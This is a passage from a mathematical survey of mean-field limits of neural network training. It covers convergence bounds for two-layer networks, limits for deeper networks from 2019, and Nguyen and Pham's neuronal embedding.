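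The kernel H changes as the neurons move; if it were fixed, this would be kernel regression. In *Mean-field theory of two-layers neural networks*, Mei, Misiakiewicz and Montanari (2019) multiplied the output by a large constant α and slowed the dynamics to match. The neuron distribution then moves at a speed of order 1/α, so H stays close to its initial value. The kernel regime is thus an early stage of the mean-field dynamics, and a larger α makes it last longer relative to the time the error takes to decay.

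### Conditions and rates

A neuron's contribution φ = aσ(w·x) has gradient aσ′(w·x)x with respect to w, which is proportional to a. When the output weights are trainable, the drift therefore has no global Lipschitz constant, and a proof has to control the size of a. The four papers of 2018 and their successors handle this in different ways. *Quantitative Propagation of Chaos for SGD in Wide Neural Networks* (De Bortoli, Durmus and colleagues, 2020) avoids the problem by fixing the output weights. In the table, D is the number of weights per neuron, M the number of examples per step, T the final time, and C a constant that differs from row to row.

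| Work | Initial weights | Network | Error up to time T |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sirignano and Spiliopoulos | exponential moment for a, fourth moment for w | σ bounded and twice continuously differentiable | no rate |
| Chizat and Bach | confined to a set that controls the gradients, such as a ball | φ differentiable, with a locally Lipschitz derivative that grows at most linearly | no rate |
| Mei and colleagues (2018) | any distribution | φ bounded; gradients of V and U bounded and Lipschitz | $e^{CT}\sqrt{\max(1/n,\eta)}\,\sqrt{D+\log(n/\eta)}$ |
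| Mei and colleagues (2019) | a in a bounded interval, any w | σ bounded; smoothness conditions as in 2018, but only on the part that depends on w | $e^{CT^3}\big(\sqrt{\log n/n}+\sqrt{\eta(D+\log n)}\big)$ |
| De Bortoli and colleagues | finite second moment | φ and three derivatives bounded for each input; a fixed | $C_T\sqrt{1/n+\eta/M}$ |

The errors in the third and fourth rows are differences in loss, and the bounds hold with high probability. The last row gives the root-mean-square distance between a neuron and its ideal copy, for a constant step size.

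Sirignano and Spiliopoulos used a compactness argument instead of comparing neurons with ideal copies. They set η to a multiple of 1/n and followed the empirical measure over about nT steps. They bounded the expected size of every neuron's weights, uniformly in n and in the number of steps, so no mass escapes to infinity. This bound and another on how quickly the measure can change guarantee convergent subsequences. Each subsequence's limit solves the continuity equation, which has only one solution for a given start, so the limits are all the same. The neurons are therefore independent in the limit, because chaos is equivalent to the empirical measure having a deterministic limit. As usual with compactness, the proof gives no estimate of how large n must be. In their experiment on the MNIST images of handwritten digits, the histograms of trained output weights were nearly identical for 10,000,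 100,000 and 250,000 neurons.

The 2018 bound of Mei and colleagues gives such an estimate, but it requires n to be much larger than D. For MNIST images, which have 784 pixels, this means many thousands of neurons. The bound also requires φ to be bounded, which excludes output weights that can grow without limit. The 2019 paper removed both restrictions, though it removed the second only for output weights that start bounded. Its proof compares the ideal neurons with the real neurons in continuous time, then the real neurons with gradient descent with finite steps, and finally gradient descent with SGD.

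The dimension drops out of the first comparison. In the coupling proof the sampling term has mean square V/n, where the constant V measures the typical squared length of the interaction. Mei and colleagues (2019) assume a bound on this length that does not involve D. The dimension returns in the comparison with SGD, and a rough count shows how. The noise in one step is η times a vector with D random coordinates, so its length is about η√D. Independent noises accumulate like the square root of their number, and T/η steps produce a total of about

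$$\sqrt{T/\eta}\cdot\eta\sqrt D=\sqrt{T\eta D}.$$

The step size must be much smaller than 1/D, and adding neurons can't make up for steps that are too large. In the task with two Gaussians whose variances differ only in some directions, the improved bound reduced the sufficient number of neurons from a multiple of the dimension to a constant.

The factor $e^{CT^3}$ comes from the output weights. Each weight moves at bounded speed, because σ is bounded and the loss does not increase along the flow. An output weight that starts in a bounded interval is therefore at most of order 1 + t at time t. The interaction between two neurons contains the product of their output weights, so its Lipschitz constant is of order (1 + t)². Grönwall's inequality exponentiates the integral of this constant over [0, T], which is of order T³. With fixed output weights, the factor is only $e^{CT}$. Training the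 output weights with Gaussian noise added to every step leaves no deterministic bound on them available. The error bound then grows doubly exponentially in T and again depends on D.

Mei and colleagues (2018) do not expect to improve even the factor $e^{CT}$ in general, because their assumptions allow unstable dynamics like those of the scalar example with the sign of its interaction reversed.

### Steps that do not shrink with the width

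All four limits of 2018 are deterministic once the initial weights are given, although SGD itself is random. De Bortoli and colleagues traced this to the step size, which they set to $\eta=\gamma n^{\beta-1}$ with a constant γ and an exponent β between 0 and 1. Setting β = 0 gives the step size of order 1/n used by Sirignano and Spiliopoulos. For every β < 1, the noise disappears as n grows, leaving the usual limit, with a mean-square error of order $n^{-(1-\beta)}/M+1/n$. For β = 1, the step size does not depend on n. The ideal neuron keeps a Brownian term with covariance proportional to γ/M, and the mean-square error is of order 1/n.

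These theorems concern a continuous-time model of SGD that gives every neuron its own Brownian motion, whereas in the actual algorithm all neurons respond to the same examples at each step. This difference matters for β = 1. If the step size stays fixed, the random parts of two neurons' movements remain correlated however wide the network is, so the neurons can be independent at best conditionally on the sequence of examples. For β < 1, the shared noise fades and the difference is harmless in the limit. De Bortoli and colleagues left a rigorous treatment of the discrete algorithm to future work.

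Their experiments confirm that randomness survives. They gave all one million neurons the same initial weights and trained the network on MNIST seven times. With β = 0.75 the runs ended at the same value of a chosen weight, and with β = 1 they ended at different values. Shared noise and separate noise would both produce such a spread, so the experiment does not test the independence claim. On CIFAR-10, the larger steps improved test accuracy by 0.5 to 1 percentage point (56.5% against 55.5% with 5,000 neurons), while training accuracy fell from 100% to between 97% and 99%. They interpret this as a mild regularising effect.

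### Reaching a global minimum

Chizat and Bach found conditions under which the flow cannot settle at a bad stationary point. Their argument is easiest to see for a bounded activation and no regularisation. Then Ψ(a, w; μ) = a g(w), where g(w) is the correlation between the current error f(x) − y and the feature σ(w·x), and a neuron moves according to

$$\frac{da}{dt}=-g(w),\qquad\frac{dw}{dt}=-a\,\nabla g(w).$$

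If the flow converges to a distribution that is not a global minimiser, then by convexity g is nonzero somewhere, say negative. Consider a region where g lies below some negative level, chosen so that ∇g does not vanish on the boundary. A neuron in this region with a > 0 has a growing output weight, and its w moves downhill in g, so it never leaves and its output weight grows forever. If a positive fraction of neurons does this, the distribution cannot converge in $W_2$. The initial distribution must therefore be chosen so that such neurons exist. It suffices to start with a = 0 and with w spread over the whole space, because this sheet of neurons separates large negative from large positive values of a. A continuous flow can bend the sheet but not tear it, and Chizat and Bach prove that there are always some neurons in such a region with a > 0.

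The theorem assumes that the flow converges, and it gives neither a training time nor a sufficient width. It also depends on homogeneity, meaning that multiplying a by a constant multiplies φ by the same constant. For the ReLU activation, max(0, s), they scale a and w together. The gradient then has jumps, so they had to replace the weights with signed squares to define the flow. In a small experiment with a target made of four ReLU neurons, training failed with 5 neurons and succeeded with 10 and with 100.

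*On the global convergence of gradient flow for wide shallow models* (Petit, Poon and Peyré, May 2026) extended the escape argument to activations that are not exactly homogeneous, including the smooth functions GELU and SiLU, and to a single attention layer with many heads. The paper also treats networks with several outputs, where a neuron's output weight is a vector that can rotate as it grows, which might drive w out of the favourable region. It constructs "escape regions" that rule this out under additional conditions on the activation or on g. The paper still assumes convergence in $W_2$, but it weakens the condition on the initial weights, since the flow exists and is unique for every sub-Gaussian initialization. This matters in practice because the 2018 theory excluded Gaussian output weights by requiring all the initial weights, or for some activations only the output weights, to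 have bounded support.

Mei and colleagues (2018) took another route, adding Gaussian noise and a penalty on large weights. The limit equation then has a single stationary distribution, and its solution converges to that distribution from every start with finite free energy (the penalised loss minus a multiple of the entropy). The number of steps does not depend on n but may grow exponentially with D, and the noise has to be weak, of order 1/D, for the final loss to be close to optimal.

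### Second moments during training

The conditions in the table restrict the weights at the start, but the drift depends on their size at every later time. Two results from autumn 2026 control that size directly. Zhang and Peyré (2026), in *Global Exponential Convergence of Two-Layer Linear Network Training*, removed the activation function. Neuron i has a vector $u_i$ of incoming and a vector $v_i$ of outgoing weights, and the network multiplies its input by the transpose of the matrix S in

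$$\Sigma=\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n\begin{pmatrix}u_i\\v_i\end{pmatrix}\begin{pmatrix}u_i\\v_i\end{pmatrix}^{\!\top}=\begin{pmatrix}A&S\\S^\top&B\end{pmatrix}.$$

A and B are the second moments of the incoming and outgoing weights. With E for the gradient of the loss with respect to S, gradient flow gives

$$\frac{d\Sigma}{dt}=-G\Sigma-\Sigma G,\qquad G=\begin{pmatrix}0&E\\E^\top&0\end{pmatrix}.$$

Since E depends only on S, the second moments evolve by themselves, without reference to individual neurons or to the width. Let J be the diagonal matrix with entries +1 for incoming and −1 for outgoing weights. Then JG = −GJ, and therefore JΣ changes at the rate G(JΣ) − (JΣ)G. A change of this form leaves all eigenvalues of JΣ fixed, so the trace of $(J\Sigma)^k$ is constant for every k. Peyré (2026), in *Mean field conservation laws*, writes out the first two constants:

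$$\mathrm{tr}\,A-\mathrm{tr}\,B\qquad\text{and}\qquad\mathrm{tr}\,A^2+\mathrm{tr}\,B^2-2\|S\|^2,$$

where ‖S‖² is the sum of the squared entries of S. They hold exactly for every finite width and for the infinite network. The second one implies that the second moments stay bounded for as long as S does. With one input, one output, initial moments A = B = 1 and S = 0, for example, a target value of S = 2 leads to A = B = √5 ≈ 2.24 at the end of training.

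The same structure prevents the weights from collapsing. If Σ starts as σ²I for some variance σ², then A and B never fall below σ² in any direction. The matrix S moves at the rate −AE − EB, so the loss decreases at a rate of at least 2σ²‖E‖². Zhang and Peyré assume that ‖E‖² is at least 2κ times the excess loss, for some constant κ > 0, and conclude that the excess loss decays at least as fast as $e^{-4\sigma^2\kappa t}$. With independent sub-Gaussian initial weights, a width proportional to the rank of the expected Σ is enough to keep almost the same rate with high probability. The bound holds for all times, without the factor $e^{CT}$. However, it applies to the loss, not to the distance between each neuron and an ideal copy, and the conservation laws are exact only in continuous time.

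Demir and Doğan (2026), in *Decomposing SGD Dynamics in Neural Networks*, proved a bound on the moments instead of an exact law for nonlinear networks trained with actual SGD. The inputs are Gaussian, the input dimension and the number of training steps grow in proportion to the width n, and each step uses a fresh example. The activation is bounded and smooth, the target is bounded, and the initial output weights are independent and sub-Gaussian. With probability tending to 1, the average of $a_i^2+|w_i|^2$ over the neurons stays below a constant throughout training, and the largest $a_i^2$ stays below a constant times log n.

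The proof begins with the average of the squared output weights, $\bar a$. Each step satisfies

$$\bar a_{\text{new}}\le\Big(1+\frac Cn\Big)\bar a+\frac Cn,$$

so after order n steps $\bar a$ has grown by at most a constant factor plus a constant. This also bounds the prediction error. The largest |aᵢ| obeys an inequality of the same form, but its starting value grows with the width: the maximum of n sub-Gaussian draws is at most of order √(log n), and for Gaussian draws it actually reaches this order. The logarithm is therefore already present in the initial weights, and training only multiplies it by a constant. With these two bounds, Demir and Doğan show that random fluctuations in the average of |wᵢ|² are negligible and that its systematic growth is limited.

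The step size here is of order 1/n, and hence 1/D, which is too large for the 2019 error bound to guarantee that SGD follows the continuity equation. The moment bound still holds. Products of weights are harder to control. To bound the average of $a_i^2|w_i|^2$, Demir and Doğan replace each $a_i^2$ with the largest one, which gives a bound of order log n instead of a constant.

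## The first limits for deeper networks, 2019

In a two-layer network, the empirical measure of the neurons determines the output and the velocity of every neuron, so one can follow the measure without tracking anything else. In February, March and June 2019, three groups derived limits for networks with more hidden layers, and each first had to find a replacement for this measure.

### Why the distribution of single weights is not enough

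Take a three-layer network, which has two hidden layers:

$$h_k=\frac1n\sum_{j=1}^nW_{kj}\,\sigma(w_j\cdot x),\qquad f(x)=\frac1n\sum_{k=1}^na_k\,\sigma(h_k).$$

The distribution that gives each of the n² entries of W probability 1/n² is not enough to describe the middle layer, because it does not determine the values the next layer receives. Suppose that half the entries are +1, half are −1, and every neuron in the first hidden layer has the same output s. If the signs alternate along each row, every $h_k$ is 0. If each row has a single sign, half of the $h_k$ are s and the other half are −s.

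Computing $h_k$ for a fixed neuron k requires the joint distribution of the weights in its row and the $w_j$. In the backward pass, neuron j is fixed instead. The signal that reaches it is proportional to the average over k of $W_{kj}\,a_k\,\sigma'(h_k)$, which requires the distribution of the weights in column j. Permuting whole rows or whole columns, along with the neurons they belong to, preserves all these averages, but shuffling the individual entries does not.

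Sirignano and Spiliopoulos explain why they abandoned a natural fix, nesting one distribution inside another. For each neuron j, one could record the distribution of $(W_{kj},h_k,a_k)$ over k. But updating $h_k$ requires the distribution of $(W_{kj},w_j)$ over j, and updating those $w_j$ requires the distributions over k again. Each level of nesting requires another, and they found no finite number of levels at which the evolution could be computed from the recorded distributions alone. It also cannot be computed from a single distribution over all pairs (j, k).

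### Neurons as random functions

Nguyen described each neuron k in the second hidden layer by a stochastic kernel $\nu_k(dW\,|\,w)$. For every vector w of first-layer weights, the kernel gives a probability distribution for the weight that connects neuron k to a first-layer neuron with that vector. Each entry $W_{kj}$ in row k of the weight matrix is then drawn from $\nu_k(\cdot\,|\,w_j)$. Suitable kernels can reproduce any given matrix, so this description alone does not restrict the weights.

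The simplification comes from a postulate that Nguyen calls self-averaging: one can replace an average over many neurons with symmetric roles by an integral. Let

$$m_k(w)=\int W\,\nu_k(dW\,|\,w)$$

be the mean weight from a first-layer neuron at w to neuron k, and let ρ₁ be the distribution of the first-layer weights. Self-averaging over j turns $h_k$ into

$$H(m_k;x)=\int m_k(w)\,\sigma(w\cdot x)\,\rho_1(dw).$$

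A second-layer neuron therefore acts on the forward pass only through the function $m_k$ and its output weight $a_k$. If ρ₂ is the distribution of these pairs, self-averaging over k gives

$$f(x)=\int a\,\sigma\big(H(m;x)\big)\,\rho_2(dm,da).$$

In the backward pass, the average over k of $W_{kj}\,a_k\,\sigma'(h_k)$ contains individual weights. For a fixed $w_j$, however, the deviations of $W_{kj}$ from $m_k(w_j)$ cancel across many neurons k, so the mean is again sufficient:

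$$\frac1n\sum_kW_{kj}\,a_k\,\sigma'(h_k)\approx\int m(w_j)\,a\,\sigma'\big(H(m;x)\big)\,\rho_2(dm,da).$$

The mean could still depend on the rest of the kernel as training proceeds. It does not, because the velocity of $W_{kj}$ is the expected value of $-\ell'\,a_k\,\sigma'(h_k)\,\sigma(w_j\cdot x)$, in which $W_{kj}$ itself does not appear except as one of the n terms in $h_k$. All weights from first-layer neurons at the same w to neuron k move by the same amount. The distribution $\nu_k(\cdot\,|\,w)$ shifts without changing shape, and its mean shifts with it. Since the first-layer weights also move, with some velocity $v_t(w)$, the mean function obeys a transport equation:

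$$\partial_tm_t(w)+\nabla m_t(w)\cdot v_t(w)=-\mathbb E\big[\ell'\,a_t\,\sigma'(H(m_t;x))\,\sigma(w\cdot x)\big].$$

Together with the equations for w and a, this describes training without reference to the width. The spread of the middle weights around their conditional mean has no effect. If these weights start independent of everything else and with mean zero, $m_k$ is initially zero for every k. This is a first example of how much independent initial weights simplify the limit.

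In a network with three hidden layers, a third-layer neuron is a function whose argument is a second-layer neuron, which is itself a function, and each further layer adds another level of nesting. Also, even with a convex loss function, the training loss is generally not convex in ρ₁ and ρ₂ jointly, because ρ₁ appears inside σ. It is convex in ρ₂ alone, because the output is linear in ρ₂. The two-layer argument for reaching a global minimum relied on the loss being convex.

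Nguyen presents the derivation as non-rigorous and supports it with experiments. In one, Nguyen trained five four-layer networks on MNIST, with 100, 200, 400, 800 and 1,600 neurons per hidden layer. The performance curves of the wider networks nearly coincided throughout training. This is good evidence that performance converges to a limit as width grows, although it does not test the equations for individual weights.

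### One layer at a time

Sirignano and Spiliopoulos avoided the growing number of weights per neuron by giving the hidden layers separate widths n₁ and n₂ and first letting n₁ grow while n₂ stays fixed. A first-layer neuron then has a fixed number of weights, d incoming and n₂ outgoing, so it can be treated as a particle in a space of fixed dimension. Their compactness argument for two-layer networks applies to these particles almost unchanged. The empirical measure of the particles converges to a limit in which only the n₂ initial output weights are random. The noise of SGD also disappears in this limit, because training takes about n₁ steps per unit of time.

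Before letting n₂ grow, they had to write the limit in a form that does not need a larger space for each additional neuron. They did so by labelling every weight with initial values instead of numbers. Let c be the initial output weight of a second-layer neuron, w the initial weight vector of a first-layer neuron, and u the initial weight between them. If the initial output weights have a probability density, no two of them are equal, so c identifies its neuron. With $e_t(x)=y-f_t(x)$ for the error, the final limit is

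$$\dot a_t(c)=\mathbb E\big[e_t\,\sigma(h_t(c))\big],$$

$$\dot W_t(c,w,u)=\mathbb E\big[e_t\,a_t(c)\,\sigma'(h_t(c))\,\sigma(\omega_t(w)\cdot x)\big],$$

$$\dot\omega_t(w)=\mathbb E\Big[e_t\,\sigma'(\omega_t(w)\cdot x)\,x\int a_t(c)\,\sigma'(h_t(c))\int W_t(c,w,u)\,\mu(du)\,\mu(dc)\Big],$$

where

$$h_t(c)=\iint W_t(c,w,u)\,\sigma(\omega_t(w)\cdot x)\,\mu(du)\,\mu(dw),\qquad f_t(x)=\int a_t(c)\,\sigma(h_t(c))\,\mu(dc).$$

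Each μ is the initial distribution of the variable that follows it, and $\omega_t(w)$ is the current position of the first-layer weights that started at w. These are integro-differential equations because the rates of change contain integrals over all initial values. They agree with Nguyen's picture. The right side of the second equation does not contain u, so $W_t(c,w,u)$ equals u plus a shift that depends only on c and w. The other equations use only the average of $W_t$ over u.

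The proof requires a bounded, twice continuously differentiable activation, bounded data, and independent initial weights that have densities and lie in bounded sets. In the second limit, letting $n_2$ go to infinity changes the output by at most a constant times $n_2^{-1/2}$ on average. The theorem gives no rate for the first limit, so it provides no error estimate when both widths are finite.

The order of the limits also restricts the theorem to networks whose first hidden layer is far wider than the second, because n₁ goes to infinity first. In general, such a result need not hold for equal widths. For example, n₁/(n₁ + n₂) tends to 1 if n₁ grows first, but it is always ½ if the widths are equal. Later theorems reach the same kind of limit for widths that grow together, so this kind of limit does not depend on sending n₁ to infinity first.

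Sirignano and Spiliopoulos also showed how a three-layer network might reach zero loss without convexity. They assume that the distribution of the weights converges during training to one with a density and finite first moments, that the initial weights cover their whole range, and that σ is bounded, analytic and strictly increasing. At the end of training, the velocity of the middle weights must vanish. Choosing a second-layer neuron with a nonzero output weight gives

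$$\mathbb E\big[e(x)\,\sigma'(h(x))\,\sigma(v\cdot x)\big]=0$$

for all v in a set of positive volume. The left side is an analytic function of v, so it vanishes for every v. With a bounded, non-constant σ, no nonzero function of x is uncorrelated with all the features σ(v·x), hence e(x)σ′(h(x)) = 0. Since σ′ is positive, the error is zero. The weak point is the assumption that the weights converge, which was open even for two-layer networks trained without a penalty or added noise.

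### Paths from input to output

Araújo and colleagues let all hidden layers grow together, with the same width n. Their networks have at least three hidden layers, and the first and last layers of weights keep their initial random values. The unit of their analysis is a path from input to output, which in a four-layer network consists of the weights

$$\big(w_j,\;W^{(2)}_{kj},\;W^{(3)}_{ik},\;a_i\big).$$

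Counting connections explains the dependence between weights on a path. A weight far from both ends of a deep network receives its forward and backward signals along many paths. Both signals are averages that become deterministic as the width grows, so the weight's trajectory depends only on its own initial value. A second-layer weight $W^{(2)}_{kj}$ starts at neuron $j$, which has only one connection from the input, so the weight's velocity contains the unaveraged term $\sigma(w_j\cdot x)$. Similarly, $W^{(3)}_{ik}$ ends at neuron $i$, which has only one connection to the output, so its velocity contains $a_i$.

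In the limit there are therefore deterministic functions $F^{(2)}$ and $F^{(3)}$ such that

$$W^{(2)}_{kj}(t)=F^{(2)}_t\big(w_j,\,W^{(2)}_{kj}(0)\big),\qquad W^{(3)}_{ik}(t)=F^{(3)}_t\big(W^{(3)}_{ik}(0),\,a_i\big).$$

Dependence along a path is therefore confined to the first two and the last two weights, for entire trajectories and not just at a single time.

### Why the drift is discontinuous

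Let μ be the distribution of the weights on a path. The value that reaches neuron i in the last hidden layer is an average over k with i held fixed. In the limit it becomes a conditional expectation,

$$h^{(3)}(a)=\mathbb E_\mu\big[W^{(3)}\,\big|\,a\big]\,\sigma(h^{(2)}),$$

where $h^{(2)}$ is the same for all neurons in its layer. (The first two layers cause no such trouble in the forward pass, because the average over j includes $w_j$ and $W^{(2)}_{kj}$ together. Training $w_j$ would require an average over k with j fixed, and hence conditioning at the input end too.)

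Conditional expectations can change abruptly when a distribution changes only slightly. Let a be uniform between 0 and 1, and set W = +1 if the m-th binary digit of a is 1 and W = −1 if it is 0. For large m, W changes sign so often as a varies that the pair (a, W) looks like a uniform number and an independent coin toss. Moving a by at most $2^{-m}$ turns one joint distribution into the other, so the Wasserstein distance between them tends to zero as m grows. But the expected value of W given a is +1 or −1 for every m, while for the independent pair it is 0.

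If $\sigma(h^{(2)})=s$, then $h^{(3)}$ is ±s for every m but 0 in the limit. The velocity of the third-layer weights contains $\sigma'(h^{(3)})$, which jumps from $1-\tanh^2 s$ to 1 when σ = tanh. The usual existence proof by iteration fails if nearby guesses for the distribution can produce very different drifts. Araújo and colleagues knew of no earlier McKean–Vlasov problem with this kind of discontinuity.

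Their solution was to find a smaller set of distributions on which the drift is continuous. They call a distribution of trajectories special if its weights $W^{(3)}(t)$ are a function $F_t(W_0,a)$ of the initial value and the output weight, and this function is Lipschitz with constant $e^{Rt}$ for some fixed R. Since a does not move and is independent of $W_0$, conditioning on a leaves an ordinary integral over the initial distribution:

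$$h^{(3)}_t(a)=\sigma(h^{(2)}_t)\int F_t(W_0,a)\,\mu_0(dW_0).$$

Neurons with similar output weights now receive similar values, which rules out the rapid sign changes in the example. For two special distributions, the average difference between their values of $h^{(3)}$ is at most a constant times their Wasserstein distance.

One step of the iteration must turn a special distribution into another special one. Suppose the velocity of a weight has Lipschitz constant V in the weight itself and $Ve^{Rt}$ in a. Two trajectories whose starting data differ by δ are then at most

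$$\delta+\int_0^t2Ve^{Rs}\delta\,ds=\delta\Big(1+\frac{2V}{R}(e^{Rt}-1)\Big)$$

apart at time t, provided they were within $e^{Rs}\delta$ of each other at earlier times s. For R ≥ 2V this is no more than $e^{Rt}\delta$, so the same R works after every step.

Repeating the step m times multiplies the distance between two special distributions by at most $(CTe^{CT})^m/(m-1)!$. For every time horizon T, this bound tends to zero as m grows, because the factorial grows faster than the power, so the iteration converges to a unique special solution. Araújo and colleagues also proved that every solution of the equation is special, which excludes any other solutions.

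### The error bound and its assumptions

For a finite network, they gave every connection an ideal weight with the same starting value, using functions such as $F^{(2)}$ and $F^{(3)}$. This is a synchronous coupling on the edges of the network instead of on separate particles. Two ideal weights that leave the same first-layer neuron share $w_j$, which reproduces the dependence in the limit. The proof compares SGD with continuous-time gradient descent and then compares the latter with the ideal weights. With step size η, the expected total error along any chosen path is at most

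$$C\Big(\sqrt{\frac dn}+\eta+\sqrt{\eta d}\Big)$$

at each step up to time T. The same bound holds for the expected difference between the loss of the network and the loss of the limit. Here d is the largest dimension of the input, the output or the signal of any single neuron, and C depends on T, the number of hidden layers and the bounds on the activations.

The first term comes from averaging over n neurons, the second from finite steps and the third from the random choice of examples. The last two resemble the errors for two-layer networks, where the dimension was the number of weights per neuron. A middle neuron has n incoming weights, so the corresponding error would be of order √(ηn), and the step size would have to shrink as the network widened. Measuring the error of each connection separately avoids this.

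The initial weights must be independent, with a common distribution in each layer and a finite first moment. This condition is weak, but the assumptions on the activations are strong. A connection may contribute any function s(h, W) of its incoming signal h and its weight W, as long as s and its derivatives are bounded and the derivatives are Lipschitz. Araújo and colleagues note that this excludes ReLU. Taken literally, it also excludes the usual product Wσ(h), which is unbounded in W, but allows a contribution such as tanh(W)σ(h) if σ is smooth and bounded.

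Bounded contributions make the small moment condition possible, because every weight then moves at bounded speed and a few very large weights cannot make the weights in other layers move fast. In an ordinary network, the backward signal multiplies weights from successive layers, so a proof has to control the size of these products in another way.

### What remained open

Nguyen left open under which conditions the equations hold and in what sense a network converges to them. Sirignano and Spiliopoulos proved their limit for two hidden layers and wrote down the expected equations for three, leaving the proof to the reader. Their theorem does not cover networks whose layer widths grow together. Araújo and colleagues covered such networks at any fixed depth, but only with frozen outer layers. They expected the proof to extend to trained outer layers if the learning rates are rescaled so that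 all weights move on the same time scale, but they did not work this out. Their theorem also does not show whether training reaches a low loss.

Nguyen and Pham later replaced all three formulations with the neuronal embedding, which gives each neuron a fixed random label and writes the weights as functions of the labels at their two ends. Probability theory had reached a related description of two-index arrays much earlier. Around 1980, David Aldous and Douglas Hoover showed that if independent permutations of the rows and columns of an infinite random array do not change its distribution, one can write its entries as

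$$W_{kj}=G(\alpha,u_k,v_j,\varepsilon_{kj}),$$

where all the arguments are independent uniform random numbers. Each row has a label $u_k$, each column has a label $v_j$, each entry has its own noise $\varepsilon_{kj}$, and α is common to the whole array.

The theory of graph limits uses the same idea. A graphon describes a very large weighted graph by a symmetric function W(x, y) on the unit square, whose value is the weight of the edge between nodes x and y. Functions that differ only by a relabelling of the nodes count as the same graphon. An n × n matrix becomes a function that is constant on each of n² small squares, so matrices of all sizes lie in one space.

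*Gradient Flows on Graphons* (Oh, Pal and colleagues, 2023) studies gradient descent on such matrices in continuous time. It proves that, with time sped up by a factor of n², the descent converges to a gradient flow on graphons over any finite time interval. Mean-field scaling raises the learning rate in a middle layer by the same factor. The convergence is in the cut distance, which compares averages over large blocks of entries. A large symmetric matrix of independent random signs is close to zero in this distance, so the limit keeps local averages but not the spread around them, much as Nguyen's equations keep only the conditional mean.

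The theorem requires symmetric matrices with entries between −1 and 1, and an objective that is continuous in the cut distance and convex up to a quadratic correction. Oh and colleagues mention multilayer networks as a motivation, but their worked examples are quantities such as the density of triangles in a graph. The rows and columns of a middle layer's matrix correspond to different groups of neurons, and each group also appears in a neighbouring layer's matrix. A single symmetric graphon has only one set of labels, so it does not capture this structure directly.

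## The neuronal embedding, 2020–2023

The mean-field limits of 2019 described each neuron by its weights or their initial values, which became harder to handle with each added layer. In a January 2020 preprint, Nguyen and Pham instead gave every neuron a random label. The label stays fixed throughout training and serves only as an input to the functions that return the weights. *Global Convergence of Three-layer Neural Networks in the Mean Field Regime* (Pham and Nguyen, 2021) covers the three-layer case. The journal version of Nguyen and Pham's preprint, which covers any depth, followed in 2023.

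### Weights as functions of labels

Take a three-layer network with n₁ neurons in the first hidden layer and n₂ in the second. Choose a label space with a probability distribution for each hidden layer, and three fixed functions. For a first-layer label $c_1$ and a second-layer label $c_2$, $w_1^0(c_1)$ is the vector of incoming weights, $w_2^0(c_1,c_2)$ the weight between the two neurons, and $w_3^0(c_2)$ the output weight. To build a finite network, draw n₁ labels $C_1(j)$ and n₂ labels $C_2(k)$ independently and set

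$$w_j=w_1^0(C_1(j)),\qquad W_{kj}=w_2^0(C_1(j),C_2(k)),\qquad a_k=w_3^0(C_2(k)).$$

The label spaces and functions form a neuronal embedding if this procedure produces the intended distribution of initial weights for every choice of widths. The matrix W has n₁n₂ entries, but all its randomness comes from n₁ + n₂ labels. Networks of different widths are samples of different sizes from the same infinite object.

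An embedding can exist only if the initial distributions for different widths are consistent, meaning that deleting neurons from a wide network leaves weights with the distribution intended for the narrower one. Weights whose variance grows with the width violate this condition.

A finite network with given weights also fits the scheme. Its labels are the numbers 1 to n with equal probabilities, the functions return entries of the weight matrices, and an expected value over labels is the average over neurons.

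### The limit equations

In the limit, the weights are deterministic functions $w_1(t,c_1)$, $w_2(t,c_1,c_2)$ and $w_3(t,c_2)$ that start from $w_1^0$, $w_2^0$ and $w_3^0$. Expected values over labels replace the averages over neurons. The forward pass is

$$h_t(x,c_2)=\mathbb E_{C_1}\big[w_2(t,C_1,c_2)\,\sigma(w_1(t,C_1)\cdot x)\big],\qquad f_t(x)=\mathbb E_{C_2}\big[w_3(t,C_2)\,\sigma(h_t(x,C_2))\big].$$

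The backward pass is

$$g^{(2)}_t(x,c_2)=w_3(t,c_2)\,\sigma'(h_t(x,c_2)),$$

$$g^{(1)}_t(x,c_1)=\sigma'(w_1(t,c_1)\cdot x)\;\mathbb E_{C_2}\big[w_2(t,c_1,C_2)\,g^{(2)}_t(x,C_2)\big].$$

With ℓ′ for the derivative of the loss at $f_t(x)$, and expected values over the examples (x, y), the weights obey

$$\partial_tw_3(t,c_2)=-\mathbb E\big[\ell'\,\sigma(h_t(x,c_2))\big],$$

$$\partial_tw_2(t,c_1,c_2)=-\mathbb E\big[\ell'\,g^{(2)}_t(x,c_2)\,\sigma(w_1(t,c_1)\cdot x)\big],$$

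$$\partial_tw_1(t,c_1)=-\mathbb E\big[\ell'\,g^{(1)}_t(x,c_1)\,x\big].$$

These are ordinary differential equations, one for each label or pair of labels, coupled through the expected values. Each additional layer adds a label space and a function of two labels, but no further nesting. With one hidden layer, the distribution of $(w_1(t,C_1),w_2(t,C_1))$ solves the continuity equation of the two-layer theory. The equations have a unique solution if the initial weights are sub-Gaussian.

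An expected value over $C_1$ with $c_2$ held fixed is still a conditional expectation, the kind of quantity that made the drift discontinuous for Araújo and colleagues. Nguyen and Pham avoid the discontinuity by comparing two candidate solutions at the same labels, using the mean square of $w_2(C_1,C_2)-w_2'(C_1,C_2)$ as the distance. If σ is bounded and the first-layer weights agree, the mean-square difference between the two versions of h is at most a constant times this distance. In the example with binary digits, the functions for two different digits disagree at half of all labels, so they are far apart in this distance even though the joint distributions they produce are close in Wasserstein distance.

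### Which weights become independent

The labels are independent and the functions are deterministic, so in the limit two weights are independent if they have no neuron in common. In a deeper network, weights two or more layers apart are therefore always independent. For example, $w_2(t,C_1,C_2)$ and $w_4(t,C_3,C_4)$ depend on different labels. Weights that share a neuron generally stay dependent, and the dependence does not weaken as the network widens.

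Suppose, for instance, that the labels are uniform between 0 and 1 and $w_2^0(c_1,c_2)=c_1c_2$. Two weights that leave the same first-layer neuron have covariance

$$\mathrm{Var}(C_1)\,(\mathbb E\,C_2)^2=\tfrac1{12}\cdot\tfrac14=\tfrac1{48}.$$

Each weight has variance 7/144, so the correlation between the two is 3/7 at every width. They are independent given their shared label, because their other labels are independent. Training can also make weights dependent, because the updates of all weights that leave neuron j share the factor $\sigma(w_j\cdot x)$.

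Propagation of chaos in a deep network is therefore a statement about neurons. Whether the histories of individual weights are independent depends on the labels of the neurons they connect.

### The coupling

To compare a network with its limit, Nguyen and Pham choose an embedding and solve the limit equations. They then sample neuron labels, build the finite network from them, and train it by SGD on fresh examples drawn independently of these labels. After t/ε steps of size ε, they compare the real weight $W_{kj}$ with the ideal weight $w_2(t,C_1(j),C_2(k))$, and do the same in the other layers.

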